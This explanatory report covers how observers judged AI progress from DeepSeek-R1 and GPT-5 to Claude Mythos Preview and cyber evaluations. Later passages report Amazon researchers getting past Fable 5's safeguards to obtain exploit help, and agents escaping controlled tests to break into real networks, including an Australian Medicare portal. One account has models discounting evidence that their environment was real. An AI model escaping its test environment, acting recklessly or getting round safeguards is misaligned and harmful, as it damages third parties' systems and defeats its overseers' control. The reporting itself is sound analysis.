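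Matthias Haslberger, who led the British experiment, has designed a study to compare the influence of a demonstration with that of expert opinion. Under the plan in *How do people reason about social protection in the age of AI?*, 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany would do a task and then watch a video of about 90 seconds showing AI's potential as a coworker or a competitor. They would also watch a video with optimistic or pessimistic expert predictions about the economy. Some would therefore see AI threaten their own work while experts assured them that the economy would benefit, and their answers would show which influenced them more.

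*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, also uses videos. The researchers randomly assign people to one of three video conditions, then measure their expectations for jobs, incomes and their own prospects, their views on redistribution and AI regulation, and whether they sign up for training.

Both designs can detect a change of opinion, but neither tests whether people understand AI's abilities better afterwards. To test this, researchers could show people a model completing a task and ask them to predict how often it would succeed in 100 attempts at the same task and in 100 attempts at a harder version. They could then run the model 100 times on each and compare the results with the predictions.

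## DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, 2025: what observers concluded from two launches

In 2025, investors, commentators and officials drew firm conclusions from two launches, and those conclusions can now be checked against later events. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. Many people concluded that powerful AI had become cheap to make and that China had caught up with the United States. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, and many people concluded that progress in AI had stalled.

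### DeepSeek's training costs

DeepSeek let anyone use R1 in a free app or download the model. A week after the release, on 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, fell by 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US history, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in Broadcom, TSMC and ASML, which also profit from demand for AI chips, fell sharply too.

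Investors were reacting to a widely repeated claim that DeepSeek had matched the best American models for under $6 million. If that were true, AI companies might need far fewer chips. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month earlier, which describes the model DeepSeek then turned into R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, and DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

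DeepSeek wrote in the same report that this sum covered only the official training run and excluded its earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. Those figures aren't the cost of R1 either, because DeepSeek shared the servers with High-Flyer, an investment fund that also used them for trading. But a company repeating DeepSeek's work from scratch would need many more chips than the final run used.

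Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a better comparison in an essay quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $30 million, V3's final run cost about a fifth as much, which is impressive but far short of the ratios people were repeating. Amodei also judged that V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, BGR reported. In his view, costs had been falling at about this rate for some time, and the news was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the latest drop.

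Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was defending American limits on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play R1 down. But DeepSeek's own report supports him on the cost. The researcher Nathan Lambert made the same point in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, and attributed the misunderstanding to the public's reaction rather than to DeepSeek. The information investors needed had been freely available for a month.

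Their conclusion about demand for chips has held up badly. By August, Altman was telling reporters that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, and that it had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Nvidia's shares were at a 52-week high on the day GPT-5 came out, according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article from the news site Puck. When training gets cheaper, developers can spend the savings on training better models, and more people can afford to use them.

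### What US politicians concluded about China

President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. David Sacks, his AI adviser, wrote that it showed the AI race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order. Two days after the crash, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China.

The belief that Chinese companies would be serious competitors has held up well. The stronger belief that China had caught up was wrong in January 2025, if Amodei's estimate is right. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. R1 was poor evidence about the executive order, because American developers had kept their lead while it was in force.

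DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with an early version of American export controls. Its success therefore showed what a company could do with slightly weakened American chips, though some commentators concluded that the controls had failed. The *Financial Times* reported, in a story cited in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, that Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, but that the company couldn't get this to work and went back to Nvidia's.

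### The disappointment with GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Altman had compared using the new model to having a PhD-level adviser on any topic. About 700 million people used ChatGPT every week, and OpenAI removed their older models without warning.

Many of the complaints were about the model's personality. Users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, and one wrote on Reddit about losing "my only friend overnight". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. ChatGPT's new automatic system for choosing which version of GPT-5 answered each question also broke for part of launch day. Altman wrote that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", in an update that Willison (2025) reproduced.

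Commentators soon drew conclusions about AI in general. *New Scientist* reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested progress was slowing, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". An Edinburgh academic asked in The Conversation (2025) whether AI had plateaued. The *Financial Times* quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, as saying it made sense for people to focus more on AI's applications than on AGI. The newspaper left out his next sentence, that the technology was still advancing very rapidly, and added it only after he complained.

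In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport summarised an argument he had made at greater length in the *New Yorker*. He wrote that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because developers had made the models larger and pretrained them on more text, but that this brought diminishing returns after GPT-4. Companies then turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared this to souping up a car instead of building a faster one. He expected it to improve products incrementally, without further large leaps, and thought readers could safely ignore the grander predictions, "at least for now".

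Newport and the other critics had some good evidence. Wildeford's round-up at the time, *GPT-5*, found that the model was roughly level with its rivals from Google and xAI on PhD-level science questions and behind xAI's Grok 4 on abstract puzzles. Benchmark scores also seemed to overstate how useful the models were. METR's trial earlier that year had found that AI slowed experienced programmers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) added that an AI agent's code for some of the same projects often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a human review.

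### What METR and Epoch AI measured

METR also tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled human needs, and most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It put GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, compared with about five minutes for GPT-4 and nine seconds for GPT-3. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports no evidence that this exponential growth is slowing.

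The research group Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, while GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. Obsolete, which set out to rebut the stall claim, conceded that figures like these suggest a relative slowdown. But OpenAI took 34 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and only 29 to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The horizon therefore doubled every 6.6 months on average in the first period and every 6.2 in the second, so by this measure progress was slightly faster after GPT-4.

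*New Scientist* had relied on tests where GPT-5 had little room to improve. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. Even a perfect score would have been only 33 points higher than GPT-4's, about half of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3. The improvement since GPT-4 was much larger on harder tests. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects, and GPT-5 solved 65%.

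### Later results

If AI had stalled in August 2025, scores on difficult tests should have stayed roughly where they were.

| Test | What it measures | Earlier score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 8% (best model, early 2025) | 74.2% with tools (November 2026) |
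| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 22% (GPT-5) | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 10% (GPT-5) | 96% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many tests combined (not a percentage) | 150 (GPT-5, then the best model) | 173 |

The Remote Labor Index is the best check on Newport's prediction because it covers whole jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attempt these jobs and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. Two months after GPT-5's launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the jobs. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on about 40%.

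Humanity's Last Exam is weaker evidence against the stall claim. Part of the rise in scores came before GPT-5, and the later score is for a model that could use tools. The exam's makers had also rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, which kept the first scores low.

The last three rows come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page, which compares the model with others. GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models when it came out and has since dropped to 71st of 242.

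Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the previous two. Growth sped up around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and the post-training behind them. Newport was right that the industry had changed its methods, but the change coincided with faster progress.

METR's later measurements also showed continued progress. In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of two hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and called this an on-trend improvement. By May 2026, it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, seven times GPT-5's horizon. The claim that progress had stalled was wrong, and good evidence against it appeared within months.

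### Why GPT-5 was a poor guide to the frontier

OpenAI had to run GPT-5 for hundreds of millions of people, most of whom paid nothing, so it had good reason to keep the model cheap. Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. Earlier generations had each used around 100 times more than the one before.

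Epoch AI argues that new reasoning techniques let developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. As a rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could match one that had needed $200 million of pretraining. Applying the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments, and competitors were catching up, so OpenAI released a smaller model. Critics such as Gary Marcus, who had long doubted that larger models would lead to AGI, treated GPT-5 as a failed test of that idea, but a smaller model doesn't test it. Altman's remark that OpenAI had better models it couldn't offer is further evidence that GPT-5 wasn't the best it could build. A developer can still use such models internally.

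Most people weren't using the best public models either. Before the launch, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, according to Altman's figures, quoted in Willison (2025). Afterwards, the shares rose to 7% and 24%. Someone who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5's reasoning version saw a much larger improvement than a commentator who had been using o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, since April. But 93% of free users still saw only the faster, weaker version on a typical day.

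Expectations made the step look even smaller. ChatGPT launched with a model based on technology nearly a year old, and GPT-4 followed less than four months later, so the public saw several years of progress in one winter. By 2025, rival companies were releasing improved models every few weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. If time horizons double every seven months, a model seven weeks newer than its best rival should have a horizon only about 17% longer. A reviewer who compares the two will see a modest gain even though the trend hasn't changed.

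Both Obsolete and Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* suggest that OpenAI would have disappointed fewer people if it had given the name GPT-5 to o3. This is plausible, and it would mean that the public's estimate of AI progress depended partly on a marketing decision.

Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, argues that iterative deployment had mostly worked before GPT-5, because policymakers had seen from GPT-4, o1 and o3 how fast AI was improving. It blames GPT-5's name and botched rollout for undoing this. Obsolete suggests that the problem may be deeper, because people dismiss each small improvement as it arrives. Better naming would have helped in August 2025, but the problem Obsolete describes is harder to fix, because OpenAI releases models in small steps to give society time to adjust, and smaller steps make it easier to think that nothing much is happening.

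Even a careful measurement of one model is weak evidence of whether a trend has changed. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes. If the doubling time had lengthened from seven months to 14 on the day after GPT-5's launch, the best model's horizon seven months later would have been 1.4 times GPT-5's instead of twice as long. An interval that wide could easily contain both values. GPT-5 was on METR's trend line, as people who answered the critics pointed out, but it added little to the evidence for continued progress, which came from the whole series of models.

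### The policy conclusions

Two days after GPT-5's launch, Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He argued that people who feared a rapid take-off had predicted that one leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and become a superintelligence. Instead, he said, five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) highlighted his caveat that this could change.

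Sacks praised the "strong improvement" in the models and didn't claim that progress had stalled. He was also right about the competition, since different companies have kept taking the lead. But close competition was weak evidence against a take-off, because someone who expected one in 2027 would also have expected several evenly matched companies in 2025. Sacks also said that people had to prompt AI heavily and check it repeatedly, and that this made predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". His description of AI was fair for most uses in August 2025. It is less accurate now that an agent can complete two in five freelance projects to a professional standard, though a client still has to write the brief.

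Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, went further and called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Nothing released that year, including GPT-5, could have proved that AGI was not imminent.

It is harder to show that GPT-5 changed any policy. Obsolete notes that soon after Sacks's post, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. But Nvidia had announced in July, before the launch, that the government had promised to license those sales. Sacks had also argued for months that the United States should compete for a larger share of the global AI market. GPT-5's reception gave officials a new argument for policies they already favoured.

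No known published poll shows that either launch changed the wider public's beliefs about AI. The mistakes about R1 and GPT-5 are on record because they were made in public by investors, journalists and officials, who follow AI much more closely than most people. If they misread the two launches so badly, ordinary users probably had little chance of telling from ChatGPT alone how fast AI was improving.

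The Trump administration became much more worried about advanced AI in 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes this to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given to only about 50 companies.

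## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview: two models announced but withheld

Claude Mythos Preview alarmed governments within hours of its announcement in April 2026, although hardly anyone outside Anthropic had used it. Seven years earlier, OpenAI had also announced GPT-2 but held it back. Both times, people had to rely largely on the developer's account of the danger, and critics suspected the developer of exaggerating to attract attention. Enough has happened since to check both warnings.

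### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model continued whatever text a person typed in and could write a few believable paragraphs before it stopped making sense. OpenAI worried that people would use it to fake news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. The company withheld the full model and let selected news outlets try a demonstration, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

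OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over almost nine months. In February it published a version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a developer sets by training a model. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared larger versions with outside researchers.

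Many academics thought the fears were overblown or disingenuous, and some called the announcement a publicity stunt. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. Newspapers ran headlines about an AI too dangerous to release, although OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, so the delay no longer kept the technology from anyone determined to have it.

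When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its research partners had shown that misuse was possible, for example by adapting GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. Researchers at Cornell found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version's 6.72, so the last step of the release added little danger of such misuse.

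So GPT-2 did far less harm than the headlines implied. The broader worry, that language models would make convincing fake text easy to produce, was correct but early, because such text became common only with much stronger models. People in 2019 were therefore right to expect this problem, but wrong if they thought GPT-2 itself was dangerous.

In a 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, a former employee who had worked on the release, replied that "none of it" had depended on that belief. He pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, sharing lessons each time, and argued that this was already iterative deployment. He also said that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution.

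Nolan reports that Brundage's larger objection was about the burden of proof. Brundage thought OpenAI was treating warnings as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which he considered a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI. He has a good point. The lack of harm from GPT-2 doesn't show that the caution was excessive, because a precaution against a 10% chance of serious harm will look unnecessary nine times out of ten, even when it was worth taking. GPT-2's staged release was closer to what Scott Alexander later asked of OpenAI than anything the company did with ChatGPT and GPT-4.

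### What Anthropic announced

The public first heard of Mythos by accident, when draft blog posts leaked from Anthropic in late March 2026. The drafts included a warning that coming models would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to crash a program or take control of it. Every major operating system and web browser had some, and one flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

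The model's skill had come from general improvements in coding and reasoning rather than specific training, so Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long. It wanted defenders to fix as much software as possible first.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and a public report within 90 days. A few people in a private online chat group reportedly gained unauthorised access on the day of the announcement.

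Anthropic also published a system card, which is 244 pages long according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it was not making generally available. The *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision to withhold the model largely to its cyber skills, and adds that Anthropic's safety policy did not require withholding it. Employees had been using an early version since 24 February.

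The card is less alarming than the announcement in some ways. It rates the overall risk of catastrophe as low and describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model Anthropic had trained, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as intended. But it also describes rare reckless actions by early versions, and warns that Anthropic's methods could be inadequate for much more advanced systems. A newspaper reader would have learned that the model was too dangerous to release, but probably not which dangers worried Anthropic and which it considered small.

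### The response of governments and banks

Hours after the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank executives together to warn them about the model. Several large American banks began testing it. The Bank of Canada called lenders to a similar meeting, and officials in India, Japan and Australia held their own. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access, although many European banks had no access themselves.

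In May, 32 members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the White House's cyber office about revising federal cybersecurity policy. On 2 June, President Trump, who had revoked Biden's order, signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

No public release had brought financial regulators together this quickly. Part of the reason is that officials had more information than a press release. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic had briefed senior US officials on the model's abilities before the launch. Meeting with banks is also a precaution that takes little effort, so it can be sensible even if the warning has only a modest chance of being right. So although the response shows that a developer can get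 governments to act on a model the public has never used, its speed is no evidence that the warning was accurate.

### Warning or marketing?

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for a cybersecurity company, told Platformer that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". He expected models that anyone can download to catch up in finding bugs within about six months, after which every ransomware gang could use them. The column's author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic and said this was partly why he had sought out experts like Stamos.

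In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), who has no such tie, also thought the caution was warranted this time, though he acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux operating system, who had noticed AI-written bug reports suddenly change from laughable to useful about a month earlier. This is good evidence that AI had become skilled at finding flaws. But few of those reports can have come from Mythos Preview, so it is also evidence that other models were already good at it.

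The sceptics relied on this second point. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, argued that one prominent test was run with important protections switched off, that freely downloadable models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "I feel that we were played", he wrote, but he also thought the demonstration proved that regulators needed to prepare.

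In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport added that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 serious flaws. He was responding partly to a *New York Times* column by Thomas Friedman, who feared that every criminal and terrorist group could hack any major infrastructure if Mythos became widely available. Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone has verified them independently.

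Much of the sceptics' evidence came from one experiment. AISLE, a security company, gave eight small, cheap models a piece of code containing one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and all eight recognised the flaw. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Marcus, Newport and the security expert Bruce Schneier all cited AISLE's work. Newport also quoted the head of the AI company Hugging Face as a separate source, but a reader commented that the quote described the same experiment.

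The experiment was also much easier than the task Anthropic had set. AISLE showed each model the faulty section of code, often with a hint, whereas Mythos Preview started from a whole program. AISLE acknowledged that its results were an upper limit on what the small models could do alone, and argued that a well-designed search program could supply them with suitable sections. That may be true, but the experiment did not demonstrate it.

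### Claims that outsiders can't test

In *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, Schneier thought Anthropic was convincing people of a step change that might not exist. Companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate. *Against credulous AI hype*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends reading launch documents as advertising but accepts that much of their content may be true.

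Withholding a model would make the company's warning more credible if it lost the company a lot of sales. It is unclear whether withholding Claude Mythos Preview did. When Anthropic released a similar model in June, it was so unsure of having enough computing capacity that it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks. It might not have been able to serve everyone in April either.

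In a comment reproduced in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf noted that Anthropic had not compared Mythos Preview with existing security tools or reported how often it raised false alarms. She argued that Anthropic prevented experts from validating its claims by keeping the model private, while presenting that decision as a public service. Withholding a model creates this problem whatever the company's motives are.

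Secrecy can feed hype because outsiders see only the examples the developer picks, as in a demonstration. Experts have to argue from evidence about other models, as they did with AISLE's experiment. People then tend to believe the developer's claim if they already trust the company and dismiss it if they don't, so secrecy can also make people underestimate a model.

Anthropic had a good reason to keep some findings secret. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, explained that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so publishing them would have helped attackers. They conceded that this secrecy made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of several unpublished reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a tiny change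 to the document gives a different code. When Anthropic later releases a report, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had that exact document in April.

The hashes show that Anthropic didn't invent those findings afterwards, but they don't show how many of its other findings were wrong. Publishing a false-alarm rate, or a test of older models on the same programs with the same budget, would not have helped attackers. Khlaaf's complaint was fair on these points. She was less fair in implying that Anthropic had allowed no independent evaluation, because it had given the model to outside testers, including government bodies, although it chose those testers itself. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) proposed independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures and funded access for academics, and noted that none of this requires making such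 a model widely available.

### Independent tests of Mythos Preview

Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the outside testers, had built a simulated company network for models to attack. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32.

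Whether the model looks like a leap or a modest improvement depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Score on CyberGym, a test using known flaws | 66.6% | 83.1% | Newport, from Anthropic's figures |
| Average steps completed in the simulated attack, out of 32 | 16 | 22 | AI Security Institute |
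| Full takeovers of the simulated network, in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 | AI Security Institute |

These results are compatible, because an attack usually fails if any part of it fails. If an attack has 32 independent steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, the model will complete the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 96%, it will complete about 27% of them. Someone looking at single steps would call this incremental, but a company defending its network would face about eight times as many successful attacks.

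The Firefox result exaggerates the improvement in another way, because nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws. Without those flaws, the model fully succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts. The test also left out some of the browser's normal protections, as the sceptics had complained.

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network that nobody was defending, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This supports a serious warning, but it is far less than what Friedman feared.

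The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. Some outside tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a much stronger version in April. The stronger version later completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the difference between the versions also explains why some commentators, who were correctly describing the early one, found Mythos Preview no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

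Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which involve building attacks from known flaws, into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI regarded CyberGym, the source of Newport's comparison, as essentially saturated, so it had little room to show a large difference. Saturation had also made GPT-5 look like a small step on HumanEval.

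The evidence on finding new flaws is much less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, and Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with the model's help. But Glasswing had also paid for a very large search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The closest to a fair comparison was a test on curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

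The sceptics were therefore largely right that finding flaws was not a new ability, but Anthropic was right that building attacks from them had improved sharply. People who followed Newport's rule of discounting company claims almost entirely would have ignored an accurate warning about that improvement. Even a reader who thought Anthropic had only a 30% chance of being right had good reason to update her software.

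Anthropic later partly answered Khlaaf's question about false alarms. The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer pointed out that the company's Glasswing update listed 23,019 findings, of which people had checked only 1,752. Of those checked, 90.6%, or nearly 1,600, were real. That is an impressive number of flaws, but the rate may not apply to the rest, because Anthropic sent the findings it considered most serious to be checked first.

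### Claude Fable 5 and the export controls

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners. Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Separate programs screen each request, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers any that appear to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The public could now use a model of this class but couldn't test its cybersecurity skills, which the argument had been about (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

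They could judge its other abilities, and the evidence on these favours Anthropic over Marcus. In METR's pilot with a research task, people using Fable 5 took about half as long as people using Opus 4.6 to achieve the same result. This is only one task, and Fable 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview, but most people would call halving the time more than incremental.

Many users complained that the safeguards blocked harmless requests. The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported a more serious complaint in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" for limiting the model's capabilities without telling users, and Anthropic backed down. Hidden limits undermine OpenAI's argument for public release, because users of a secretly weakened model will underestimate what the developer has built.

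Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that, in further tests, every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one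 of its smallest.

In April, sceptics had objected that cheap models could find the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Anthropic made the same kind of argument in June. The argument is stronger this time because Anthropic reports that weaker models reproduced the whole demonstration, while AISLE had tested only part of the task. Both disputes show how little a single example reveals about a model. Non-specialists can find an easy flaw as frightening as a hard one, and after two months of hearing about Mythos, officials had reason to expect the worst. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so this interpretation depends heavily on Anthropic's account.

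The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional safeguard against the Amazon technique. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch". Meanwhile, OpenAI was also withholding a model from the public, at least for a time, having limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

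### Later evidence

Anthropic's forecast that similar abilities would soon spread has held up well. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. Unlike the network in the April test, this one was hardened against attack and had no deliberately planted way in. The typical cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

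The test still had no active defenders, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The test also can't show what Mythos Preview could have done in April. But it greatly weakens the objection that AI succeeds only against artificially easy targets, and it took less than eight months. Stamos's forecast about downloadable models is harder to judge. By June, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws in Amazon's report, but this is weak support for the forecast because several other models could find them too.

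The best evidence about Mythos Preview itself may be its attack on HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July, describes how the model and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK was not yet in use, and its designers withdrew it the day after the paper was published.

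Anthropic chose which result to publish, so the HAWK attack doesn't show how often the model fails at such problems. But cryptographers could check the attack without having access to Mythos Preview or trusting Anthropic, because it is a mathematical attack on a published method.

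## The agent incidents disclosed in 2026 and the polls that followed

The AI Security Institute has models attack simulated networks to avoid harming anyone. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the public learned that AI agents had also been breaking into real networks, mostly while developers were testing the agents or using them internally. Several company leaders called for AI development to slow down, and pollsters quickly asked Americans for their views.

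### What the companies disclosed

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). During one controlled test, OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked into another company's systems, and at first neither company knew, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). In June, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't hear about it until September.

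Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models between 30 July and 9 September. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins during their own tests.

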